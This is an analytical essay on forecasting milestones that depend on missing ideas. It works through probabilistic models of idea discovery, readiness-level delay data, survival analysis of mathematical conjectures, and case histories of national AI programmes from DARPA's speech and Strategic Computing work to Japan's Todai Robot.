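In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, published a model that forecasts when AGI will arrive, based on a count of past insights and a guess at what share of the necessary ones they represent. According to a review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI, the model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 design that helped neural networks retain information over long sequences. It fits a straight line to the running total since 1945 and extends the line until the total reaches the estimated number needed for AGI.

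The forecast depends almost entirely on the guess about what share of the insights has already arrived. If insights had accumulated at a constant rate from zero in 1945, the number of insights would cancel out of the calculation. By 2018, 73 years had passed, so someone who thought half the insights had arrived would expect to wait another 73 years, until 2091. Someone who thought 80% had arrived would expect AGI in 2036, and someone who thought 10% had arrived would expect to wait about 657 years.

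Users of the model can enter their own guess or use a Pareto distribution, whose long tail allows for the possibility that people have found only a tiny share of the ideas needed. With that distribution, Epoch AI puts the model's probability of AGI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. When Epoch's staff rated five models for trustworthiness, they gave this one 3% of their total weight.

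The straight line assumes that insights arrive at a constant rate, which is doubtful. They might arrive more slowly over time if researchers find the easy ones first, or faster as more people and money enter the field. A straight line also leaves out the randomness of each wait. If insights arrive once every five years on average and four are missing, the line reaches the goal after exactly 20 years, and the only uncertainty left is whether four is the right number.

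The Median Group also assumed that more computing power would not keep improving AI's problem-solving without new insights. Progress since 2018 has weakened that assumption. Developers have made AI far more capable largely by scaling, which means training bigger models with more data and computing power using broadly known methods. The Median Group's model has no input for scaling or for small technical improvements, which have also added up. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, cites an estimate from a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The required time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, through a long series of records.

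Forecasters who started from computing power have generally expected AGI much sooner. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s, and a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2050. This approach has also failed, as when Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

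Scaling and insight are also hard to separate. Larsen points out in a forum post that the benefit of a better algorithm often depends on the model's size and the benchmark. An idea that looks minor in a small model may matter a great deal in a large one, so some of the progress credited to scaling may be due to ideas. The Median Group's model mistakenly treated new insights as the only source of AI progress, though the group could still be right that AGI needs insights nobody has had.

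### Four ideas and ten years

In the example, the number of missing ideas is known and the wait for each is random. If four teams search at the same time and don't depend on each other, each has a chance of 1 − e^(−2) = 0.865 of finding its idea within ten years. The project needs all four, so its chance is:

0.865⁴ = 0.56

If the ideas have to come in series, nobody can start looking for the second until somebody has found the first. Ideas then arrive at an average rate of one every five years, or two in ten years. The number that arrive follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k arrivals is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!. The project fails if only zero, one, two or three ideas arrive:

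e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) = 0.857

Its chance of success is therefore about 14%. The series project takes 20 years on average, and the parallel one takes 10.4. The parallel project averages more than five years because it has to wait for the slowest team.

The parallel project's advantage depends on having four teams. Suppose instead that one team splits into four equal groups, that each group's rate is proportional to its size, and that people who find their idea join the remaining searches. The combined rate stays at one idea per five years, as in the series case, and the chance is again 14%. More researchers help most when the ideas don't depend on each other. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has argued that some alignment research is serial, meaning that some ideas must come before others.

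Davidson also modelled AGI as several independent goals, all of them necessary, and got a result that seems to contradict the example. With the chance of success in the first hundred years held at about 25%, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because his model assumes only that the work is unfinished, so it allows for the possibility that just one goal remains. In the example, four ideas are definitely missing, so the chance of early success is much lower.

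### If AI speeds up the search

Suppose AI systems multiply all four rates by five, so that the average wait for each idea falls to one year. In the series case, the expected number of arrivals in ten years is now ten, and the chance that fewer than four arrive is:

e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7) = 0.01

The project's chance of meeting the deadline jumps from 14% to 99%.

Now suppose AI speeds up three of the ideas but not the fourth. The three fast ideas take three years on average, which leaves about seven for the slow one, and the chance that it arrives in seven years is 1 − e^(−7/5) = 75%. The exact answer averages over every possible total time, u, for the fast ideas:

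∫₀¹⁰ (u²/2) e^(−u) × [1 − e^(−(10 − u)/5)] du = 0.74

Even if AI found the other three ideas instantly, the chance would be only 86%, because the slow idea would still have to arrive within ten years.

| Chance of finishing within ten years | Ideas in series | Ideas in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 14% | 56% |
| All four ideas five times faster | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Three ideas five times faster, one unchanged | 74% | 86% |

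Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up some kinds of discovery much more than others. METR compared rates of public discovery before and after January 2026 and found the clearest jump in security flaws. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR found a weaker acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in seven series that track improvements to algorithms, including chess software and data compression.

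These figures cover only published discoveries, so they may miss those that AI companies keep private, and some of the rise in security flaws found may reflect more spending on the search. They also stop in August 2026, before that autumn's major proofs. Still, given these figures, a uniform fivefold speed-up looks optimistic. METR also notes that when scientists can measure progress on a problem with a single number, its answers are usually easy to check. If one of the four ideas is hard to check, AI may well not speed up work on it.

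### What independence and constant rates leave out

Some of the missing considerations improve the project's chances. The waits may depend on a shared cause, such as how hard the whole field is. Suppose the average wait is equally likely to be two years for all four ideas or eight years for all four. The average is still five years, but the chance of finishing the series project in ten years is 73% in the easy case and 4% in the hard one, or 39% overall, nearly three times the original 14%. The estimate is also no longer memoryless, because the forecaster will learn which case is true as time passes. A long wait for the first idea would suggest that the others will be slow too.

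Other omitted factors lower the chances. Researchers may have missed a necessary idea, and a fifth idea would reduce the series figure from 14% to 5%. If engineering a working system from the ideas takes two years, only eight years remain for the search, and the original 14% falls to 8%. Some of the ideas may also not exist. If each of the four has a 10% chance of not existing, the project's chance of success is at most 66% (0.9⁴), however much AI speeds up the search.

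The rates can also change, for instance if researchers lose their funding halfway through. When Davidson simulated several sequential steps, the chance of finishing in any given year began very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. A constant rate is most misleading for a new field, where it overstates the chance of early success.

### Giving each idea a share of the schedule

A ten-year plan for the example might allot two and a half years to each of the four ideas. Each idea has only a 39% chance of arriving within its allotted time, and the chance that all four do is about 2%. The project's chance of finishing within ten years is higher, at 14%, because an early idea can make up for a late one.

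The chart becomes more misleading as the work goes on. If the first three ideas arrive exactly on schedule, the project looks 75% complete and on time, but the chance that the fourth arrives in the remaining two and a half years is only 39%. If the first idea hasn't arrived by the end of its bar, the project looks one step behind, but its chance of meeting the deadline has fallen to about 7%.

Even if the planners allow five years for each idea, the true average, the 20-year plan still has a 43% chance of running late. For a 90% chance of finishing on time, they would need to allow about 33 years. In contrast, an engineering project might have four stages that also take five years each on average but are typically off by only one year. If the delays are independent, the whole project is typically off by two years, and 24 years would almost certainly be enough.

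Planners could show the difference by giving each idea a range of dates instead of a bar. An idea with an average wait of five years has a 10% chance of arriving within about six months, a 50% chance of arriving within three and a half years, and a 10% chance of taking more than eleven and a half years.

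## Statistical records of engineering projects and solved problems

To set a realistic range of dates for each step of a plan, planners need to know how far similar steps have missed their dates. Engineers can learn this from records of costs and schedules. For conceptual problems, researchers have used lists of mathematical conjectures, with the year each was posed and the year it was settled, if it has been.

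### Testing cost trends on later years

Farmer and Lafond tested their cost forecasts on past data and found the trends fairly stable. As they fitted the model to more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, its errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology's rate of improvement were constant. The results include some technologies whose rates changed abruptly, but these changes were too rare and too mild to ruin the forecasts.

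Stable trends can still give imprecise forecasts, because yearly shocks accumulate. Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs. If a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, a typical yearly shock is about as large as a year's progress, so a ten-year forecast can easily be off by several years' worth of progress. The method's advantage is that forecasters know in advance roughly how large their errors are likely to be.

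There is less evidence for long horizons because many of the cost records cover fewer than 20 years. The 6,391 test forecasts also overlap heavily, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of non-overlapping forecasts would.

Expert forecasts have sometimes been much less accurate than trend extrapolation. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

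### Technical maturity and delay

A cost trend covers a whole industry, but a planner usually wants to know whether one project will finish on time. That depends partly on how much its engineers still have to find out. The technology readiness level, a nine-point scale that NASA introduced in the 1980s, comes closest to measuring this directly.

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared the technology readiness level of 28 NASA programmes at the start with how late each programme finished. They calculated each programme's level by averaging the levels of its components, giving more weight to expensive ones, and rounding down. In the table, a delay of 100% means a programme took twice as long as first planned. The last column comes from a curve they fitted to the longest delay at each level.

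| Level | What engineers have done | Average delay | Longest delay (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | no data | no data |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | no data | no data |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works | no data | no data |
| 4 | Tested components in a laboratory | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | Tested components in a relevant environment | 57% | 118% |
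| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in space | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight | 7% | 21% |
| 9 | Flown the system successfully on a mission | no data | no data |

Less mature programmes ran later on average, and their delays varied more. At every maturity level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. Dubos and colleagues found this surprising at levels 4 and 5 and suspected that those programmes had started with generous schedules.

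They used these figures to calculate how much spare time a programme needs. If delays follow a normal distribution, a programme that starts at level 6 needs to add 43% to its first time estimate to have an 80% chance of finishing on schedule, and one that starts at level 4 needs to add about 130%. These numbers are rough because each level had only about six programmes and the normal distribution was an assumption.

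Auditors have found a similar pattern in weapons development. *Best Practices* (1999), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, covers 23 technologies from six companies and five military programmes. Products whose key technologies were at readiness levels 6 to 8 when development began met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to do so. Military programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns. The Army began developing one anti-tank weapon when its key technologies were at levels 2 and 3, and the programme's cost grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%.

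Later reviews compared more programmes. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), development costs rose by an average of 9% in programmes that began with mature technologies and by 41% in the others. Delays differed less, at 7 months (9%) for the first group and 13 months (13%) for the second. GAO reported cost growth of about 5% for the first group and 35% for the second in 2006, and GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) gives about 3% and 32%. These reviews cover many of the same programmes, so their results are not independent. Programmes with immature technologies may also have been more ambitious in other ways, which would explain part of the gap.

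Mature projects also look punctual partly because companies don't set dates for them until the uncertain work is over. Ford spent ten years bringing its voice controls to level 8 before putting them in the 1999 Jaguar. The satellite maker Hughes waited more than ten years for its solar cells to be ready before developing a new satellite. None of that time counts as a delay to the product, so it doesn't hurt the company's record of meeting its dates.

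Mature technology doesn't guarantee that a project will finish on time either. McKeon (2012), in *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems*, followed eight weapon programmes through nine years of GAO reports. Six had significant delays and overruns after declaring their technologies mature, and McKeon concluded that readiness levels are a poor guide to performance. Eight programmes are too few to overturn the averages, and the finding doesn't show that programmes with immature technologies would have done equally well. But it suggests that delays and overruns often have other causes. In many cases the share of finished engineering drawings fell after reaching 98% or more, perhaps because engineers had to redesign parts they had thought complete.

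The US military still often starts programmes before their technologies are mature. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), this was true of 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025, although programmes in the scheme are supposed to take five years. For the largest conventional programmes, the average time to deliver a first capability has risen to more than 12 years.

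Readiness levels are less useful for milestones that depend on missing ideas. Even level 1 requires someone to have observed the basic principles, so a project that still needs an unknown principle is below level 1. Dubos and colleagues had no data on programmes below level 4, so the average delay of about 470% that their curve would give at level 1 is only an extrapolation. They quote a GAO statement that nobody can estimate how long a satellite will take when its critical technologies are still in the early stages of "discovery and invention".

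### Old forecasts of new technologies

Long-range technology forecasts include goals at much earlier stages. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel of judges in Richard Albright's 2002 review of the list found that fewer than half had arrived on time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and below half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady improvements in the underlying technologies, such as cheaper and more capable chips.

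This fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that cost trends tend to continue, but it doesn't show how well people forecast goals that depend on missing ideas. Albright sorted the innovations by field, and a field such as medicine includes both goals that needed a new idea and goals that didn't. To separate them, someone would have to judge which innovations still needed an unknown idea, using only what people knew in 1967. Kahn and Wiener also chose innovations they thought very likely, so they probably left out many goals with no known route.

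### How long conjectures stay open

A missing idea is easier to identify in mathematics, because a conjecture stays open until someone proves or refutes it. In New Scientist in December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used the histories of 18 solved problems to estimate about a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, describe the method as building a distribution of those 18 problems' waiting times.

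The obvious weakness is that all 18 problems had been solved. Suppose mathematicians settled three of five conjectures after 10, 30 and 60 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 40 years. The median wait for the solved ones is 30 years, which is too short an estimate because it ignores the combined 60 years that the other two have gone unsolved.

Statisticians handle this with a survival method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each open conjecture up to its present age and then drops it, since nobody knows what will happen next. For the five conjectures, the calculation goes as follows:

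- At 10 years, all five are in the count and mathematicians solve one, so the estimated share still open is 4/5, or 80%.
- At 30 years, three are left in the count and mathematicians solve one, so the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.
- At 60 years, only one is left and mathematicians solve it, so the share falls to zero.

The estimated share of conjectures still unsolved first drops below half at 60 years, twice the median time to solution for the solved conjectures alone. The method assumes that an open conjecture has the same prospects as others that were still open at its age.

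Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this estimator to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. AI Impacts collected the data in 2014 and updated them in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted them closely. At that rate, mathematicians settle half of the conjectures in 117 years, with a steady hazard rate of about 0.6% a year.

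Hisano and Sornette also started from a Wikipedia list. They looked up the year each conjecture was first stated and the year it was settled, and dropped 16 whose exact dates they could not find. That left 144, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open in January 2012. They then removed all waits shorter than 20 years, because the list seemed to lack many conjectures that mathematicians had settled fairly quickly.

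Next, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures and looked for a distribution of waiting times that would reproduce both the ages in the real list and its ratio of solved to open conjectures. A constant 1% chance of being solved each year fitted well, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. Three other distributions fitted about equally well, and they chose the constant rate because it was the simplest. Their data therefore can't rule out a hazard rate that changes as a conjecture gets older.

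### The forecasts for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette used their model to revisit the New Scientist forecast and estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. The problem was still open in December 2026.

One miss is weak evidence against either forecast, since a miss was as likely as a hit if the right probability was 50%, and more likely if it was 41%. Suppose an observer had considered the 50% forecast and a rival forecast of 10% equally credible. The rival forecast implied a 90% chance of a miss, so after the miss the observer should raise its credibility only modestly, from 50% to 64%. Ten misses in ten independent forecasts of 50% would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen only about once in a thousand times if the forecasts were right.

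The 41% figure may wrongly count years that had already passed, which would be a more serious problem than the miss. At a steady 1% a year, a problem posed in 1971, when Stephen Cook stated P versus NP precisely, would have a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 years. A steady rate of 1% gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12 years, and Bergal's half-life gives 7%. Hisano and Sornette write that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but they don't show the calculation, so the match with 41% could be a coincidence. If they did count from 1971, their model implied that the problem would probably stay open.

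*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) compares the steady rate of 1% a year with a rule that uses only a problem's age. If we observe a problem at a random moment in the time it stays open, there is a 75% chance that it isn't yet in the last quarter of that time. In that case, it will stay open for at least another third of its present age. An 87-year-old conjecture therefore has a 75% chance of staying open for at least another 29 years, and the steady rate gives almost the same answer. For a 200-year-old conjecture, the age rule gives a 75% chance of at least another 67 years, while the steady rate gives only 51%.

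Lipton and Regan dated P versus NP from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel and found that the age rule gave a 50% chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208. They also noted that the rule easily fails when someone doesn't encounter the problem at a random time. Lipton heard about P versus NP within months of Cook's 1971 paper, so the rule would have made him almost certain that somebody would solve it within a few decades.

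### What the lists leave out

People remember a conjecture because it resisted many attempts or because much else depended on it. Lists of conjectures therefore contain too few that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades, which makes the typical wait look too long. This bias matters a lot when forecasting a new problem, since nobody knows yet whether it will become famous, and less when forecasting another famous old one. Bergal notes that people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would bias the lists in the opposite direction.

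The growth of mathematics also makes it hard to measure how long conjectures take to solve. In Hisano and Sornette's data, the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. At that rate, mathematicians pose about seven times as many conjectures each year as they did a century earlier. Most conjectures on a list are therefore too recent to have had a long wait, whatever the true distribution of waiting times is. Hisano and Sornette concluded that this growth "essentially hides" the distribution. For the same reason, Bergal had few old conjectures for estimating the chance of a very long wait.

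More mathematicians, better tools and accumulated knowledge might also raise the hazard rate. A critic made this objection to Arbesman and Courtland's forecast in New Scientist in 2011. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) give some evidence against it in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. They looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long the proofs had taken.

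That result is weaker than it looks, because the sample again contains only solved conjectures. If mathematicians suddenly became twice as productive, they would settle old conjectures as well as new ones, so the average age of conjectures when proved might stay the same or even rise. The data also end before the AI proofs of 2026, and those proofs make a rate estimated from earlier centuries harder to defend.

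Hisano and Sornette judged that the data were too few, and mathematics too changeable, "to allow for a meaningful conclusion". They offered the 41% only as a best guess. At the two estimated rates, a famous open conjecture would have a roughly 6% to 10% chance of being solved within ten years. A forecaster could start from that range but would then have to adjust it for new tools and any progress on the problem itself.

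Bergal suggests that these waits may also help estimate how long theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, to the extent that such problems resemble mathematical ones. But the conjectures were already clearly stated, so the lists don't include the time spent working out what the problem was.

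## Case histories: national AI programmes

Goals in AI are usually vaguer than mathematical conjectures, which state exactly what has to be proved. But since the 1970s several governments have funded AI programmes with dated targets, some of which are precise enough to check. The planners also recorded how they expected to succeed, so we can compare their intended approach with the one that eventually worked.

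### Speech understanding, 1971–1976

In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme to build a computer system that understands connected speech, meaning sentences spoken without pauses between the words. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work as Speech Understanding Research. The group proposed that the system should accept many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, misinterpret less than 10% of its input, and process each utterance on a fast computer within a few times the utterance's length.

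A team at Carnegie Mellon University met these targets with a system called Harpy, which it demonstrated in September 1976. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, made semantic errors 5% of the time and responded about ten times faster than expected.

In 1971 nobody could have listed the steps to this goal. Researchers had almost no experience with connected speech, and Reddy, a member of the team, estimates that they faced between a million and 100 million possible designs. The team therefore built a series of systems that it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and got 45% of words wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, represented every permitted sentence as a path through one large network and searched all the paths at once. It was more accurate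 but five to ten times slower. Harpy kept the network but followed only the paths that were close to the best match so far, a method called beam search. It got 3% of words wrong.

The narrow target also helped. Harpy's network could contain every permitted sentence only because users had to follow a fixed grammar for retrieving documents. The team designed a more ambitious system, Hearsay-II, to handle sentences outside any fixed grammar. It made semantic errors 16% of the time with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one, so it would have missed the target.

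Reddy calls the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction "realized on time and within budget". He was judging his own team's work, but the targets were numerical and Harpy beat them. But according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a later DARPA programme, the agency had withdrawn all support for speech recognition by 1976 because progress seemed inadequate.

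### Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–1992

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its engineers planned to build computers around logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. Many processors would draw these conclusions in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

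The project's hardware goal was to build a working prototype in three planned stages. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, reported that it had completed the prototype and was ready to try it on larger problems. Building it was difficult, but the engineers knew what kind of machine they wanted and could divide the work into parts. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised them for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software, and for their enormous gains from parallel processing.

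According to Roland and Shiman, the wish for machine translation was a large part of the project's motivation. Nobody knew how to write down enough facts and rules for a computer to translate ordinary text well, and a faster inference machine didn't solve that problem. Today's translation systems learned from large collections of text and don't need a logic-programming computer.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the project strengthened Japan's computer research but that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the same decade. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, consider industrial competitiveness the wrong standard for judging the project, because the government meant to fund basic research for the international community. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the project produced no commercial results, but it doesn't show that logic programming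 was a good route to machines that understand language.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

Alarm in the US Congress over the Japanese project helped DARPA win money for its own programme. The founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million and promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the programme.

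The dates were partly a way to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, thought research too unpredictable for a detailed schedule and wanted to follow whatever looked promising. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would not pay for a vague "technology base". In Roland and Shiman's account, quoted by the Good Science Project, a science policy group, he reasoned that goals had to be "time specific". For the vehicle, the programme manager Clinton Kelly asked computer-vision researchers what they could achieve by when, then raised their figures by about 20%. The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

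DARPA estimated the computing power the vehicle would need by scaling up from laboratory experiments. Its vision system would have to perform 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers could perform 30 to 40 million. To navigate, it would need an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. That system would need about 6,500 rules and have to run 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems averaged about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. DARPA had estimated how much faster computers had to become, but faster computers would be enough only if someone already knew how to program them to see. Armstrong and Sotala found the same problem in forecasts that tied human-level AI to the computing power of the brain.

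The table lists some of the programme's main technical goals. The middle column is a judgment made with hindsight.

| Goal | Main limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that perform a trillion operations a second by 1996 (a goal adopted during the programme) | Engineering | Reached after the programme ended |
| Recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, in moderate noise | Mostly engineering by 1983 | Working by 1993 |
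| Drive on roads at up to 80 km/h by 1990 | Ideas about vision | 20 km/h in 1987 |
| Drive across country at up to 10 km/h by 1989 | Ideas about vision | 3.5 to 5 km/h in 1987–88 |
| A general-purpose expert system that runs 12,000 rules a second | Ideas about reasoning | Abandoned |

Vision was the greatest disappointment. The vehicle's first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The next one assumed that the ground was flat, a third failed on curves, and a fourth ran too slowly on the onboard computers. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt from other vehicles all caused errors. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the vehicle completed about 75% of its cross-country runs, but the engineers had chosen routes that avoided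 obstacles too small for it to detect. Roland and Shiman write that the machines could process the incoming data, but that nobody had algorithms to interpret the images as quickly and accurately as a person does.

One of the missing ideas came too late for DARPA's vehicle. In 1991, a year after the deadline, a neural network called ALVINN drove at more than 80 km/h. Earlier programmers had chosen by hand which road features a computer should look for, but ALVINN learned them from examples of a person driving. Neural networks had been absent from mainstream research on machine perception for nearly 20 years and returned only after researchers found a practical way to train networks with several layers.

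The date also depended on how people defined the task. By 1989 a vehicle developed by a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had reached 100 km/h by relying on the regular layout of the autobahn. It could not detect obstacles, and puddles or dirt on the road markings could cause it to make errors.

Language researchers did much better. Those working on programs that interpret English text and queries exceeded the original targets for vocabulary and error rate. Speech researchers succeeded with statistical models like the ones Dragon had used in 1974, so by 1983 they already had a central idea and mainly had to improve it.

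DARPA had a list of components for expert systems but no proven way to combine them. It paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose system that others could fill with their own rules. Both improved individual parts, such as methods for testing alternative hypotheses, but neither produced the system DARPA wanted. Jack Schwartz, who took over the responsible office in 1987, had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming in narrow fields and rested on no general principle. He let the contracts run out. Expert systems written for a single purpose continued to work well. The navy used two for planning, and supporters of DART, a logistics system, say its help in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything the programme had spent on AI.

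A May 1993 GAO report, quoted by Roland and Shiman, criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware while software remained too primitive to make its highly parallel computers useful. In *Computer technology*, a reviewer for Issues in Science and Technology nevertheless thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, since there are few agreed measures for judging such programmes. That is reasonable for the programme as a whole, but it is easy to judge whether a vehicle met a speed target.

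### The Todai Robot, 2011–2016

The clearest test of a goal held back by missing ideas is Japan's Todai Robot project, named after the common abbreviation for the University of Tokyo. The National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 to reunite the separate branches of AI research. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives two goals: a high score on the national university admissions test by 2016, and a pass in the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam in 2021. The researchers didn't write the exam, so they couldn't make it easier. The university also sets new questions every year, so tuning a program to old ones is less likely to work.

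The program improved for several years and then stalled. *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016) reports that the program did no better in its fourth mock exam than the year before, with a deviation score of 57.1. Deviation scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the program did better than roughly three-quarters of candidates if scores followed a normal distribution. Its score was far below what the University of Tokyo requires. It had improved a lot in physics but got worse in mathematics.

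In November 2016 the team announced that it was giving up the attempt. The Japan Times (2016) quoted the project's director, Noriko Arai, as saying that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The team had about five years left, but that time would help only if somebody could work out how to make a program understand what it read.

General-purpose language models have since passed the exam. LifePrompt, a Tokyo company, has tested OpenAI's ChatGPT on Japanese entrance exams since 2024. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* reports that it scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the national test, in the subjects that applicants to one of the University of Tokyo's humanities programmes usually take. ChatGPT failed the university's own exams in 2024. In 2026 it outscored the best human candidate and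 got full marks in mathematics, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*.

On those 2026 exams, the newest tested, ChatGPT scored 503 points out of 550 in science and 452 in humanities, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 in science, while the best human candidate for the most competitive science programme scored 453. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation school, marked the written answers. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that ChatGPT's lowest score in any of 15 subjects on the national test was 90%, in Japanese, so language was still the weakest area but no longer a serious obstacle.

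AI systems had therefore reached the project's goal within about four years of its deadline, although their developers were not working towards this exam. The developers also had no agreed theory of what it is to grasp meaning, and researchers still dispute the question.

### Fixed tasks and open-ended ones

Engineers in these programmes often reached their hardware goals. Speech researchers also met their targets twice. Both times the planners had fixed the size of the vocabulary, and in the 1970s they had restricted the grammar as well. The goals that researchers missed were more open-ended, such as driving over varied ground in any light or answering whatever an examiner might ask.

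The planners also tended to be wrong about which methods would work. The Japanese engineers relied on logic and DARPA on expert rules, but the systems that eventually succeeded at driving, translation and exams learned from examples. More computing power helped. The National Research Council observes that road-following speeds rose about 10,000-fold during the 1980s, in step with computing power. But by its figures computing power rose only about 200-fold, which suggests that better methods contributed a good deal.

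Progress on the exam also required a new idea before scaling could help. In 2017, the year after the Todai team gave up, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers then improved these models largely by scaling them, and later by training them to reason step by step. Nobody in 2016 could have scheduled the invention of the transformer, but a few years later a company could plan a larger model and estimate its cost, so part of the problem had become engineering.

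The delays varied widely. ALVINN passed DARPA's speed target a year late and ChatGPT passed the Tokyo exam about four years late, while good machine translation arrived more than two decades after the Fifth Generation project ended. When a plan depends on an unsolved conceptual problem, there is reason to distrust its date, but the delay may still be short.

### Management, money and markets

Missing ideas are only one explanation for these failures. Roland and Shiman put much of the blame on management. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long. Directors kept leaving, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted the work. DARPA also signed the contracts in the wrong order, so the company building the vehicle started before many of the researchers who were supposed to supply its vision software. Public demonstrations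 then pushed the company's engineers towards quick fixes.

Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, describes Britain's Alvey Programme as a five-year, £350 million programme for advanced information technology, due to end in June 1988. Brian Oakley, who directed it until 1987, later considered its impact disappointing. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he credits it with improving collaboration between companies and universities and with training skilled technologists, but argues that paying for research isn't enough to create a high-technology industry. A programme can therefore meet its technical goals and still look like a failure if nobody sells the results.

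Management and markets surely explain part of the outcome, but they don't easily explain why some goals fared so much better than others. Speech and vision researchers worked for the same agency in the same decade, under the same changes of leadership, yet the speech group exceeded its targets while the vision group fell far short. The comparison is imperfect because the vehicle was the programme's showcase and its engineers faced more pressure. Still, better management would not have supplied a method for recognising a road in shadow. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature.

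Lack of money is harder to rule out as an explanation. The companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini have spent far more than the Todai team ever could, and a richer team might have found a way sooner. But in 2016 the team could not have known what to spend more money on.

A handful of famous programmes can't establish how well researchers forecast milestones of this kind. They are not a random sample, and people may remember them because they promised so much. Several depended on the same small community of researchers, so they are not independent. Dates chosen to impress Congress are also weak evidence of what researchers expected.

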